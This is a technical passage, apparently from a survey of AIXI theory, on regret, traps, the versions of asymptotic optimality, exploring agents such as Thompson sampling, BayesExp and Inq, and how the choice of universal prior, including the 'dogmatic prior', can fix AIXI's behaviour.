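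The earlier bandit agent never tried the right arm because it had a fixed horizon and gave the generous environment a weight of only 1/129. This changes if the agent lives for m steps without discounting and m is large enough. A learner that pulls the right arm once and then keeps to the better arm has a regret of 0 in the generous environment and 0.5 in the stingy one, or about 0.496 on average under the prior. By the derivation above, the Bayes-optimal agent's regret in the generous environment is at most 129 × 0.496, or 64, for any m. An agent that never tries the right arm loses 0.4 per step there, so its regret exceeds 64 after 160 steps. The Bayes-optimal agent must therefore try the right arm if m is greater than 160. With geometric discounting, the corresponding condition is a discount factor above 0.99375, and the earlier agent's was 0.99.

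Replacing the stingy environment with a trap removes this guarantee. Suppose that in the more probable environment, one pull of the right arm ends all reward forever. The expected reward from pulling it is at most 1/129 × 0.9 per step, or about 0.007, compared with 0.5 for the left arm, so trying the right arm is not worthwhile however long the agent's lifetime. The theorem does not apply, because no agent can learn both environments. An agent that never pulls the right arm has linear regret in the generous environment, and one that pulls it has linear regret in the trap environment.

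For the same reason, the theorem gives no guarantee for AIXI's full class. It applies only if some policy is self-optimizing in every environment in the class, and no policy is self-optimizing in both μ₁ and μ₂.

The standard exception is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes, for an agent with an unbounded effective horizon. The agent keeps returning to the same states, so it can test every action repeatedly and no single test does permanent damage. The horizon has to grow without limit so that the benefit of a test eventually exceeds the reward it gives up, as in the bandit. The survey extends learnability to finite-state environments that the agent only partly observes, provided that from any hidden state some policy eventually reaches any other with probability one. Its rule of thumb is that a class is learnable if no mistake made within a short period is too harmful in any environment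 in the class.

The exception applies to an agent whose hypotheses are all of this kind. AIXI also gives weight to environments with traps, even when the true environment has none. If it considers an action likely enough to be a trap, it may never take the action and so never find out that it was harmless.

### Whether to exclude traps or change the standard

Researchers disagree about how to respond. Some want to keep regret as the measure of learning and add an assumption about the environment that makes traps avoidable. Others would keep the wide class of environments and stop requiring an agent to do well in all of them.

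One reason to make an assumption about the environment is that a theory of intelligence should explain why intelligent agents are effective in the actual world. Optimality under a prior guarantees only good average performance over imagined worlds. A Bayesian agent that thinks it plausible that raising its left arm will bring eternal punishment never raises the arm, yet it is still Bayes-optimal. People have often been bolder, with good results. Early experimenters with electricity and chemical reactions knew too little physics to be sure that they would not cause a catastrophe. Evolution has also produced new genes for billions of years without any of them destroying all life. Perhaps, then, the world is favourable to learners, in that one person or a small group cannot easily cause irreversible harm to everyone.

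One proposal makes this idea more precise by dividing exploration into layers. A simple learner explores first, falling into traps at a rate of at most ε₀ per unit of time, and stops after a period T₀ short enough that ε₀ × T₀ is far below 1. If its risk were one in a million per year, for example, 10,000 years of exploration would carry a total risk of about 1%. A more powerful learner then starts with the knowledge gained so far, which keeps its own rate of falling into traps low, and so on. The assumption allows for deadly traps, but only where the earlier layers have provided enough knowledge to avoid them.

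Critics reply that people avoid some dangers by reasoning about them, not because the environment is favourable. People could work out that a nuclear war would be a disaster without starting one. Recognising that chlorofluorocarbons damage the ozone layer took scientific knowledge that no individual could have gathered in a lifetime. The survival of life is also weak evidence that the environment is safe, since most species have gone extinct and nobody could observe a history in which everything had died.

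The critics' main objection is that the guarantee would make an agent explore traps. Leike and colleagues concede that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because it might contain "hidden treasure". If an agent that uses Thompson sampling gives a probability of 5% to the hypothesis that a nuclear war would be beneficial, it has a 5% chance of starting one each time it draws a new hypothesis. If the probability stayed at 5%, the chance of a war would exceed one half after 14 draws. The critics would instead give the agent a sensible prior, let it maximise expected value, and accept that it will do badly in some environments.

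Defenders of regret bounds answer that by "learning" they mean only that the agent does not know the true environment at the start. It need not proceed by blind trial and error, and may well conclude by reasoning that an action is too dangerous to test. They expect an agent could discard the hypothesis in favour of war before acting on it, but they have only a suggestion of how to prove this. They also question the example of chlorofluorocarbons, because governments acted after some of the damage was visible, which makes the case poor evidence about dangers that must be avoided at the first attempt.

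The two positions are closer on why simple priors work at all. Evolution may have given people a prior that suits the world, but this explains human success only if a simple, suitable prior existed. One might exist because the laws of physics are the same everywhere and the effects of most local actions stay local and fade. These regularities let an agent learn about large dangers from small, harmless experiments. Nobody in the exchange proved a theorem based on these observations.

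A formal assumption of this kind is hard to state, because environments that are harmless individually can make a class unlearnable when combined. μ₁ and μ₂ each form a learnable class on their own, but the class containing both is unlearnable. Making it learnable would require excluding one of them, and they are symmetric, so there is no reason to prefer either. One could instead require that the agent always learns about a trap before reaching it, but this comes close to assuming that the class is learnable, which the assumption was supposed to establish.

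The critics are right about choices like the one between μ₁ and μ₂, where no evidence is available and an agent can only follow its prior. An assumption that excludes such choices makes guarantees possible, but they hold only in worlds that satisfy it. The survey describes the real world as "full of traps" and how an agent should act among them as a big open question.

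## Asymptotic optimality: acting well in the long run

No agent can have sublinear regret in every computable environment, because some environments contain traps. Asymptotic optimality is a weaker standard because it doesn't count losses that the agent can no longer undo. Several agents meet some version of this standard in every computable environment, but AIXI does not.

### Strong, weak and in-mean versions

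Let π be the agent's policy, μ the true environment and h the history before step t. The gap between the best value still attainable and the agent's own value is

gap(t) = V*(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h)

In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), Lattimore and Hutter defined two versions of the standard. A policy is *strongly* asymptotically optimal for a class if gap(t) goes to zero with probability one in every environment of the class. It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average of the gaps at steps 1 to t goes to zero with probability one in every such environment. Leike and colleagues use a third version, asymptotic optimality *in mean*, which requires the expected value of gap(t) to go to zero. Strong optimality implies both weak optimality and optimality in mean, but neither of those implies the other.

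A bandit in which one arm always pays 1 and the other always pays 0 shows the difference. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 pulls the worse arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The gap at each of these steps is at least 0.01, so it does not go to zero, and neither does the expected gap, because nothing is random. But the agent makes only 20 wrong pulls in its first million steps, and its average gap goes to zero. The agent is weakly optimal, but neither strongly optimal nor optimal in mean.

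Suppose an agent divides time into stretches from step 2^n to step 2^(n+1). At the start of each stretch it decides, with probability 1/n, to pull the worse arm throughout. The expected gap goes to zero as n grows, so the agent is optimal in mean. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so with probability one there are infinitely many bad stretches. By the end of each one, the agent has spent at least half of its steps so far on the worse arm. Its average gap therefore does not go to zero, and the agent is not weakly optimal.

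### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly optimal in the class of all computable environments. Orseau refuted this in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) and extended the result to agents with an infinite horizon and to every fixed prior. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key idea of the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They found this surprising because researchers normally assume that a Bayesian agent strikes the right balance between exploring and using what it knows. Orseau returned to the subject in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013).

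*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example of how this happens. At each step, starting from step 0, an agent can take a safe action with a reward of 0.5 or pull a lever. The lever's reward is either 0 forever, or 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a prior probability of 1/2 to the reward being 0 forever and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to it being 1 from step i on. The discount factor is 0.9.

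At step 0, the chance that the lever already pays is 1/4. If it does, the agent can have a value of 1. If it does not, the agent loses one step's reward and can then return to the safe action, for a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A pull is therefore worth at least

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875

This exceeds 0.5, so the agent should explore. A failed pull at a later step rules out every environment in which the lever would already have been paying. After a failure at step 100, the chance that it will ever pay is only 1/103. Even if we assume that the agent gets a value of 1 in all those cases, another pull is worth at most

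102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1 = 0.455

The agent now prefers the safe action. As in the earlier bandit, it learns nothing from this choice, so it never pulls the lever again. By the same calculation, a failed pull at any step from 9 onwards permanently ends exploration, because a failed pull always lowers value by 0.05 while the chance of success falls with every failure.

If the lever starts giving reward at step 1,000, the attainable value from then on is 1, while the agent's value stays at 0.5. The average gap between the two therefore approaches 0.5, so the agent is not even weakly optimal. A different prior could make this agent wait longer before giving up, but Orseau's result means that no fixed prior solves the problem for all computable environments.

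### A reward behind a long run of bad actions

An agent that explored more than AIXI might do better, but Lattimore and Hutter showed in their Theorem 8 that exploring more also has limits. Their proofs use pairs of environments that the agent can tell apart only by performing a test that sacrifices reward.

Suppose a deterministic policy π is strongly optimal, and let the discount factor be 0.99. The agent has two actions, up and down. In the first environment, up always gives reward 0.5 and down always gives reward 0. The best policy always plays up, so the value of π must approach 0.5. The next 29 steps always carry slightly more than a quarter of the remaining discount weight, so if π plays down 29 times in a row, its value at the start of that run is at most 0.374. This can happen only finitely often, so there is a step T after which π never plays down 29 times in a row.

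The second environment is the same as the first until step T. After T, up still pays 0.5 and down still pays 0, except that the 29th down in a row pays 1 and so does every down after it. π never plays down 29 times in a row after T, so it receives the same rewards in both environments and, being deterministic, takes the same actions. Its value in the second environment is at most 0.5. An agent that plays down from now on receives 0 for 28 steps and then 1 forever, for a value of at least 0.99^28 = 0.755. The gap stays above 0.25, so π is not strongly optimal after all.

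The second environment is computable even if nobody can work out T from π, because a program can simply contain the number T. The proof covers every computable discount function by adjusting the length of the run so that the run carries a quarter of the weight. Kim and Lee draw the stronger conclusion that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can guarantee an eventual gap below 1/4.

Weak optimality avoids this problem under geometric discounting. The test always takes 29 steps, so an agent can repeat it forever at longer and longer intervals, and the share of its life spent on tests goes to zero. But if step k has weight 1/(k(k+1)), no deterministic policy can be even weakly optimal. The total weight from step t onwards is then 1/t, and half of it falls on the next t steps, so the agent looks ahead in proportion to its age, as it does with the weights 1/k².

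Suppose up always pays 0.5 and down always pays 0.25. If a policy plays down at every step from t to 2t, its value is more than 1/16 below 0.5 during the first half of that run. Those steps make up a quarter of all steps up to 2t, so the policy's average value over those 2t steps is more than 1/64 below the optimum. A weakly optimal policy can do this only finitely often, so again there is a last time T.

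In the matching second environment, playing down at every step from some t after T to 2t makes every later down pay 1. The policy never does this, so its value stays at or below 0.5. An agent that plays down from step t onwards receives 0.25 over half of the discount weight and 1 over the other half, for a value of about 0.625. The gap is therefore at least about 0.125 at every late step, and so is its long-run average.

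The required test takes as many steps as the agent's age, so an agent that starts one at age 1,000 spends the next 1,000 steps on it. By the end of a test, the agent has spent half of its steps so far on that test, so even rare tests keep the average gap from going to zero. Lattimore and Hutter expect the same result for any computable discount function whose horizon keeps reaching a fixed multiple of the agent's age, but they did not prove it.

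### Agents that keep exploring

Randomised policies can avoid the result for deterministic policies. A randomised policy's value is an average over the actions it may take next, so a bad action with a probability of one in a million hardly lowers that value. An agent can let its probability of exploring fall towards zero and still explore infinitely often. For example, if it explores with probability 1/t at step t, the expected number of explorations is infinite.

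Lattimore and Hutter constructed a weakly optimal agent that explores in random bursts. It goes through a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At each step n, it has a probability of 1/n of starting a burst of about log n random actions. These bursts take up roughly a hundred of the first million steps, and the fraction of steps spent on them goes to zero. Their length grows without limit, so they eventually become long enough for any test of fixed length. If the agent's current hypothesis leads to bad decisions often enough to matter, some burst will eventually refute it. Lattimore and Hutter believed that a similar component would make AIXI weakly optimal too.

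Exploring with random actions is inefficient. BayesExp, which the same two researchers presented in 2014, chooses its tests by how much it expects to learn from them. It measures learning by *information gain*, the logarithm of the ratio of an environment's new weight to its old weight, averaged over environments using the new weights. BayesExp explores for an effective horizon whenever the expected gain from doing so exceeds a threshold that slowly falls to zero. Otherwise it takes the Bayes-optimal action.

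In the earlier bandit, the generous environment had a prior weight of 1/129. One pull of the right arm reveals the true environment, for an expected information gain of 0.045 nats. The Bayes-optimal agent never makes this pull, but BayesExp does once its threshold drops below the expected gain. It then has nothing left to learn and stops exploring. With a larger class of environments, BayesExp may keep learning forever, but if the prior has finite entropy, the total expected information gain is finite, so exploration becomes rarer and rarer.

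In Leike and colleagues' version of Thompson sampling, the agent draws an environment at random from its posterior and follows the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon before drawing again. Thompson sampling has no separate mode for exploring. The tolerance ε that defines the horizon shrinks towards zero over time. In the same bandit, each draw has a 1/129 chance of selecting the generous environment. If ε is 0.01, each draw governs 459 steps, so the agent would pull the left arm for about 59,000 steps on average before switching permanently to the right one.

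Their Theorem 4 states that this policy is optimal in mean for every countable class that contains the true environment. The proof relies on the convergence of on-policy predictions. The weight of the true environment μ does not go to zero, so the agent keeps drawing μ and following its optimal policy, which I will write as π(μ). The same holds for any other environment ρ that keeps a noticeable weight. Both π(μ) and π(ρ) are then part of the agent's own behaviour, so for an environment ρ that keeps its weight, μ and ρ must come to agree on the values of both policies. Once they agree to within δ,

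V*(μ) ≤ V(π(μ), ρ) + δ ≤ V*(ρ) + δ ≤ V(π(ρ), μ) + 2δ

The middle inequality holds because no policy has a higher value in ρ than the optimal one. An agent that draws the wrong environment ρ therefore loses at most 2δ by acting on it. If ρ predicts more reward than is available in μ, the agent eventually tests that prediction and ρ loses its weight.

Leike and colleagues also derive sublinear regret from optimality in mean when the environment is recoverable and the discount function meets their conditions. Sublinear regret does not imply optimality in mean, however. The agent that pulls the worse arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is not optimal in mean, even though its regret grows only logarithmically.

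Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because the agent commits to each environment it samples. Leike and colleagues prove this with a class of environments in which a first step away from a steady reward of 0.5 pays off only if a path further on has opened. The path may open at any time or never. If it never opens, the agent can't rule out that it will open later, so it keeps sampling environments in which it is open. Each time, it takes the first step and must then take a useless second step instead of turning back. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent's value falls about 0.005 short of the optimal value infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, but Leike and colleagues left that question open.

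In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) constructed the first policy known to be strongly optimal for all computable environments. They called it Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. For every m, Inq finds the m-step plan with the highest expected information gain, called an *expedition*. At each step, it considers expeditions that start now and those that could have started earlier. It takes the next action of a given expedition with a probability proportional to its expected information gain, capped at 1/(m²(m+1)). If it picks no expedition, it takes the Bayes-optimal action.

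Inq decides at every step whether to continue an exploratory expedition, so it never commits to a long run of bad actions. But it has a positive probability of completing any expedition that would be informative, so it learns the consequences on-policy. Since the prior has finite entropy, the expected information gain and the probability of exploring both go to zero. Once both are small, the agent's predictions are accurate for every plan within its horizon, including plans it rarely follows, so the Bayes-optimal action is close to the truly optimal one.

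This scheme makes long expeditions extremely rare. For a plan of five steps, the probability limit is 1/150 at each step, so the chance of completing it through these decisions alone is at most one in 76 billion. The proof also requires a bounded horizon, such as the one geometric discounting gives. If the horizon grows, it may grow faster than the agent learns about the distant consequences of its actions. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in this class.

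They also tested an approximation of Inq in small grid worlds where one cell dispensed a reward with probability 0.75. Over 50 simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, it performed about as well as approximations of BayesExp and Thompson sampling. On a 20 × 20 grid, it matched BayesExp and did better than Thompson sampling. They suggest that Thompson sampling often drew an environment whose dispenser lay beyond its planning horizon of six steps, and then moved at random. Exploring such a grid well only requires visiting new cells, so the experiment is weak evidence of how these agents would perform in harder environments.

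AIQI, the agent of Kim and Lee, has no model of the environment. It uses a Bayesian mixture to predict its own discounted reward over a fixed number of future steps, given its history and a proposed action. At every step it acts at random with a small fixed probability τ, and otherwise takes the action with the highest predicted reward. As its predictions improve, its choices improve too, and it must then predict the rewards of the improved behaviour. Kim and Lee prove that the gap between AIQI's value and the optimal value eventually stays no larger than a chosen ε, provided that τ is at most ε(1−γ)/10, where γ is the discount factor, and that other parameters are set suitably. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, this permits at most one random action per 10,000 steps on average. Because AIQI never stops exploring, the gap does not vanish completely.

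AIQI's mixture has to include the true distribution of its returns, which depends on AIQI's own policy and therefore on the mixture itself. Kim and Lee satisfy this condition with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that can answer questions about programs that consult the same device. The guarantee also covers only histories that AIQI generates itself. If another policy generated the history, AIXI learns to act optimally if any policy can, but AIQI may not.

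Kim and Lee also show that any policy with their guarantee in every environment of a class eventually comes within ε of the Bayes-optimal value under the mixture. This is consistent with AIXI being Bayes-optimal and lacking the guarantee, because the agents have different histories. The exploring agent has already run its tests and updated its beliefs on the results. AIXI has not run them, and under its beliefs the reward it expects to lose by testing still exceeds what it expects to gain.

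The guarantees differ in several respects, although all of them assume that the agent's class contains the truth:

| Agent | Guarantee | Environments | Main further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Hutter's agent | Weak | Deterministic and computable | Geometric discounting |
| BayesExp | Weak | Computable, including random ones | Finite-entropy prior; horizon grows more slowly than age |
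| Thompson sampling | In mean | Any countable class | None on the growth of the horizon |
| Inq | Strong | Computable, including random ones | Finite-entropy prior; bounded horizon |
| AIQI | Gap eventually at most ε, with probability one | Any class for which its mixture contains the true returns | Geometric or faster discounting; fixed random exploration |

### No time limit and no protection from traps

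None of these guarantees has a known rate of convergence, which Leike and colleagues attribute to how little they assume about the environment. AIQI and Thompson sampling both satisfy their theorems in the environment that hides a reward behind 29 downs in a row, but they could take a very long time to find it. If AIQI plays up except when it acts at random, which happens once in 10,000 steps, it would need about 5 × 10^124 steps on average to produce the 29 downs. Thompson sampling would be much faster because it follows a whole plan at once. If environments with the hidden reward had a combined weight of 2^−30 and the agent followed the plan for each environment it drew for 459 steps, it would find the reward after about 5 × 10^11 steps.

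An agent in a trap also meets the standard, because no policy could do better from there. Lattimore and Hutter consider this problem unavoidable for agents that learn in environments with traps, and note that other guarantees for Markov decision processes have the same problem.

In a 2020 paper, Cohen and colleagues proved that asymptotically optimal agents must keep trying dangerous actions. They assume that the true environment offers no "heaven", meaning that no course of action brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1. Under this assumption, if a recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring, then with probability one a strongly optimal agent carries out any given computable plan of fixed length in that kind of situation infinitely often.

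The proof again uses a second environment. Suppose the agent tries a one-step plan only n times. Another computable environment behaves like the true one until the plan's (n+1)th trial, then gives the maximum reward for ever. The agent never makes that trial, so it can't distinguish the two. In the second environment one more trial has value 1, while the agent's value stays below 1, so the gap between the two values never closes. For longer plans, the proof adds one step at a time. If an agent carries out the first m−1 steps infinitely often, it keeps reaching a point where one more step might bring the maximum reward for ever, so it has to take that step infinitely often too.

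Some of these plans may destroy the agent. If one of them has at least a 1% chance of doing so each time the agent tries it, the agent's chance of survival is at most 37% after 100 tries and less than one in 20,000 after 1,000. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability one, every possible event, including the agent's destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means roughly that the agent no longer gets recurring opportunities to cause the event with more than some fixed small probability. They call an agent "incapacitated" if its own destruction has become inaccessible, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before that happened.

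A similar theorem holds for weakly optimal agents if the opportunities arise in a positive fraction of all steps. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything in this way even if the environment offers a heaven. AIQI also tries every sequence of actions infinitely often, because it gives every action a fixed positive probability at each step.

These results have the same weakness as the guarantees they are used to criticise, because they don't indicate when the destruction will happen, and an agent might work well for billions of years first. The term "incapacitated" also covers some harmless cases, such as an agent that has dismantled the only machine able to destroy it. Still, the proof shows that the danger follows from the standard itself, so a better method of exploration cannot remove it.

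One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, even though this meant he might miss a great benefit for the rest of his life. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump, so Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when it judges the risk too high. AIXI's failure to explore is harder to defend in the lever example, where the agent loses only 0.05 on a failed pull.

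### The cost of exploration in a harmless environment

Exploration can lose more reward than it gains, even when no action is dangerous. Leike and colleagues compare Thompson sampling with the Bayes-optimal policy in a class of n bandits, each with n + 1 arms. The first arm gives a reward of 1 − ε in every bandit. One of the other arms gives 1, a different one in each bandit, and the rest give 0.

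Let n = 100 and ε = 0.001, and give the bandits equal prior weights. The Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the first arm, because searching for the best arm would lose far more reward than the extra 0.001 per step would gain. Over 100 steps its regret is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. Thompson sampling draws one of the 100 bandits and pulls the arm that would be best there. If the arm yields no reward, the agent rules out that bandit and draws another. Even if it can draw again after each pull, it tries about 50 arms on average before it finds the right one, so its regret is about 50.

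Thompson sampling then has no further regret, while the Bayes-optimal agent keeps losing 0.001 at every step, so Thompson sampling overtakes it in total after about 50,000 steps. But with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 50,000 steps away has about 10^−218 times the weight of a reward now. Leike and colleagues acknowledge this tension between discounting, which favors the present, and a standard that concerns only the distant future.

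They also describe a way to reduce the short-term loss of reward. If the class contains its own mixture ξ, as AIXI's does, Thompson sampling can give ξ a prior weight close to 1. This weight never changes, because ξ's predictions always match those of the whole mixture. An agent that gives ξ a weight of 0.999 follows the Bayes-optimal policy on all but about one draw in a thousand and remains asymptotically optimal in mean. However, it learns more slowly. In the bandit with the generous environment, the average wait before the agent first tries the right arm would rise from about 59,000 steps to about 59 million.

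## How the choice of prior decides what AIXI does

Orseau proved that AIXI eventually stops exploring under every fixed prior, but the prior determines when it stops and what it does afterward. The prior depends on the universal machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Changing the machine raises the error bound for prediction by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter showed that no such bound can hold for AIXI's actions. On some universal machines AIXI is indifferent between all actions, and on others it follows a policy someone chose for it in advance.

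The proofs use the freedom in the definition of a universal prior. Such a prior only has to give every environment in the class a positive weight, with a total of at most one, and some program has to be able to approximate the weights from below. So we can take any universal mixture ξ, shrink all its weights by the same factor, and give the weight this frees to any single environment ρ in the class:

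ξ′ = q × ξ + q′ × ρ, where q > 0, q′ ≥ 0 and q + q′ ≤ 1

The result is again a universal mixture, even if q is one in a billion.

### A prior that makes all actions equal

The first construction applies to an agent with a lifetime of m steps and two actions, 0 and 1. It uses a machine like the one that flipped a predictor's output symbols, but this one flips the agent's actions. The machine reads m random bits and then an ordinary program. Whenever the nth random bit is 1, it flips the agent's nth action before passing it to the program. It is universal for the same reason as the earlier machine.

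If a program gives a reward of 1 for action 1 and nothing for action 0, the new machine rewards action 0 instead at any given step for half of the prefixes. All prefixes have equal weight, so both actions have the same expected reward, and the same holds for every other program. Experience doesn't help, because a reward at the first step reveals only the first random bit, which has no bearing on later steps. Every policy is therefore Bayes-optimal, and AIXI's actions depend entirely on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter call the resulting prior the *indifference prior*.

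The construction is odd in two ways. Every program on the new machine is longer than m bits, so an agent with a lifetime of a million steps would have no hypothesis shorter than a million bits. The theorem also no longer applies if the agent lives longer than m steps and the machine isn't changed to match.

### The dogmatic prior

The second construction works for any lifetime and leaves most short programs short. Choose a computable policy π, a universal mixture ξ and a small number ε. Then define an environment ν as follows. As long as the agent has taken only the actions that π would take, ν produces percepts with exactly the probabilities that ξ gives them. From the first other action onwards, it gives a reward of 0 for ever. This environment belongs to AIXI's class, because a program can compute what π would have done, compare it with the agent's actions, and otherwise approximate ξ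 from below. Now mix the two:

ξ′ = ½ × ν + (ε/2) × ξ

By the mixing rule, ξ′ is a universal mixture. After rescaling, ν has a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and the original mixture has ε/(1 + ε). For ε = 0.01, these weights are 0.9901 and 0.0099.

Suppose the agent has followed π so far and its history is h. Since ν copies ξ along π, both give h the same probability, and Bayes' rule leaves the weights where they were:

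weight of ν given h = ½ν(h) / (½ν(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)) = 1/(1 + ε)

No observation that the agent makes while following π can lower this weight, whatever the true environment is.

Next, compare the agent's options. If it keeps following π, its prospects are the same in ν as in ξ, so

V(π, ξ′, h) = V(π, ξ, h)

If it takes any other action, it gets nothing in ν. In the original mixture it can get at most the maximum value of 1. The value of deviating is therefore at most

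1/(1 + ε) × 0 + ε/(1 + ε) × 1 = ε/(1 + ε)

For ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.0099. Whenever V(π, ξ, h) is above 0.01, following π is the only Bayes-optimal choice. The bound allows for everything the agent might learn by deviating, because it is calculated as if the agent would receive the maximum reward at every later step if ν were false.

Leike and Hutter named this the *dogmatic prior* because the threat of punishment makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary doctrine π. AIXI departs from π only when it expects almost no reward from following it.

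### A bandit with a poor arm and a good one

Suppose the left arm of a bandit always pays 0.1 and the right arm always pays 0.9. Let π be the policy of always pulling the left arm, and let ε = 0.01. By the theorem, AIXI stays on the left arm at a given step if V(π, ξ, h) exceeds 0.01, where h is the history so far.

This condition must hold at every step, and it applies to the value forecast under ξ rather than the true value of 0.1. It might fail at the start if ξ gave most of its weight to environments in which the left arm gives almost no reward. As the rewards of 0.1 accumulate, the forecast converges to 0.1 by on-policy value convergence. After that, the condition would fail only if ξ predicted that about nine tenths of the future reward would disappear.

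If ε is small enough, AIXI pulls the left arm forever. An agent that always pulls left has only one possible history in this bandit, and the forecasts along it are all positive and converge to 0.1. They therefore all stay above some positive number, and ε only has to be smaller than that number. AIXI's regret then grows by 0.8 per step, even though bandits are a learnable class. In a Markov decision process, a dogmatic prior can likewise keep AIXI in any loop of states that gives it some reward.

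A single pull of the right arm would end this. The environment ν rules out a reward of 0.9 after a deviation, so its weight would drop to zero and leave the agent with the ordinary mixture ξ. AIXI never makes that pull as long as the condition holds. Agents with extra exploration eventually do, and Leike discusses Thompson sampling as one remedy. With ε = 0.01, only about one Thompson draw in 101 would select a hypothesis other than ν. If each draw governs 459 steps, the agent would stay on the left arm for at least 46,000 steps on average.

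### When the agent looks only one step ahead

An agent with a dogmatic prior may abandon the policy the prior favors only when it expects very little reward from that policy. Suppose an agent predicts a sequence of bits and receives 1 for each correct prediction and 0 for each wrong one. Let the favored policy, π, predict every third bit correctly and get the others wrong. Its average reward is 1/3, while guessing at random would earn 1/2. With a long horizon, the agent expects about 1/3 from π and at most 0.0099 from anything else, so it keeps following π and making wrong predictions.

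Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction if its horizon is always a single step. It still learns the sequence while following π, so it can tell when π's next prediction is likely to be wrong. At such a step, following π is worth almost nothing because later rewards don't count, while deviating is worth up to 0.0099. The agent deviates once the probability it gives to π's next prediction falls below about 1%. The resulting reward of 1 refutes ν, and the agent predicts normally from then on.

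A short horizon doesn't help the agent in the bandit, because the left arm gives a reward of 0.1 on the next step, which is still more than 0.0099. The predictor can break from the dogma because at some steps the dogma requires an action with no immediate reward.

### Whether such a machine is unnatural

One objection to these results is that nobody would choose such a machine. Making this objection precise requires a test that separates natural machines from unnatural ones.

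One candidate for measuring a machine's bias is the length of the compiler, the program that makes one machine run the programs of another. A machine with a strange bias might be hard to describe on an ordinary machine U, or might need long programs for ordinary tasks. Leike and Hutter calculated upper bounds on the compiler's length in both directions.

| Prior | Extra bits to run the bad machine on U | Extra bits to run U on the bad machine |
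|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |

The indifference machine fails this test for any agent with a long lifetime, because running U on it takes m extra bits. The dogmatic machine can run every program of U with only 7 extra bits when ε = 0.01, and 20 when ε is one in a million. Describing the dogmatic machine on U also takes few extra bits if π is a policy as simple as "always pull the left arm".

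Seven bits raise the limit on total excess log loss over the agent's entire life by 7 × ln 2, or about 5 nats, which makes almost no difference to prediction. But they are enough to keep AIXI on an arm that gives a ninth of the reward of the other.

A stricter limit on compiler length would reduce the damage but not prevent it. A limit of one bit still permits ε = ½, which gives ν a weight of 2/3 and makes deviating worth at most 1/3. AIXI would then stay on an arm from which it expects a reward of 0.6 even if the other arm gave 0.9. The test also depends on the reference machine U, so it only moves the problem to the choice of U, as Leike and Hutter concede. They still say that both of their machines should count as unnatural. This is sensible for the dogmatic machine, which gives about 99% of its weight to one unsupported prediction of punishment, but compiler lengths alone do not justify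 the judgement.

### A failed search for the natural machine

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tries to define what makes a universal machine natural. He begins with a string s of a million random bits, which has a probability of about 2^−1,000,000 on an ordinary machine. He then defines a second machine that prints s when its input is 0, and runs the ordinary machine on the rest of any input that starts with 1. This machine is also universal, but it gives s a probability above ½.

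The second machine needs only one extra bit to imitate the first, but the first needs about a million bits to imitate the second, because it must be given s. Müller conjectured that unnatural machines are in general hard to imitate, and he tried to use this idea to assign a probability to every universal machine.

His method is a random walk over universal machines. After a universal machine has read one bit of input, it processes the rest as some machine would, and the walk moves to that machine. Each step uses a random bit, excluding any that leads to a machine that is not universal. If the share of time the walk spends at each machine settled to a fixed value, those shares would be natural weights for the machines. Averaging over all machines with these weights would then give each string a probability that depends on no particular machine.

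Müller proved that the shares do not settle down. He constructed an endless chain of universal machines in which the ith imitates the next one with probability 1 − 2^−i, using i bits of input. A walk that starts at the first machine goes down the chain for ever with a probability of at least

(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × … ≈ 0.289

The chain has a positive chance of never returning to the machine it started from, so the machines have no long-run shares. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

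Some restricted sets of machines do have stable shares, but Müller found that one can't single out any such set as the natural one. If every machine in such a set renames its outputs according to the same fixed computable rule, the new set works equally well and usually gives different probabilities. In his example, a string that describes a box of gas can list the particles' positions before or after their velocities, and there is no physical reason to prefer either order. He argues, but does not prove, that every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine must fail because of this same ambiguity.

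This approach might not have excluded dogmatic machines even if it had succeeded. Müller shows that, where stable shares exist, if machine B can imitate machine A with n bits, then A's share is at least 2^−n times B's. His machines do not receive actions as input, but if the bound also held for machines that do, a dogmatic machine with a short description would keep a noticeable share.

### What machine-independence would leave

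*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone agree on one simple machine as a "Schelling point", an option that people would settle on because they expect others to do so. If this machine has short interpreters for the other machines that appear in the proofs, the exact choice has little effect on the constants in prediction bounds. But this requirement doesn't exclude the dogmatic machine, which can run the agreed machine with seven extra bits, so its interpreters are at most seven bits longer.

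*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) uses the results about bad priors as a partial guide to what "natural" must mean. Any class of machines with desirable properties for induction must restrict the weights it allows, because arbitrary weights can produce a mixture that favours anything.

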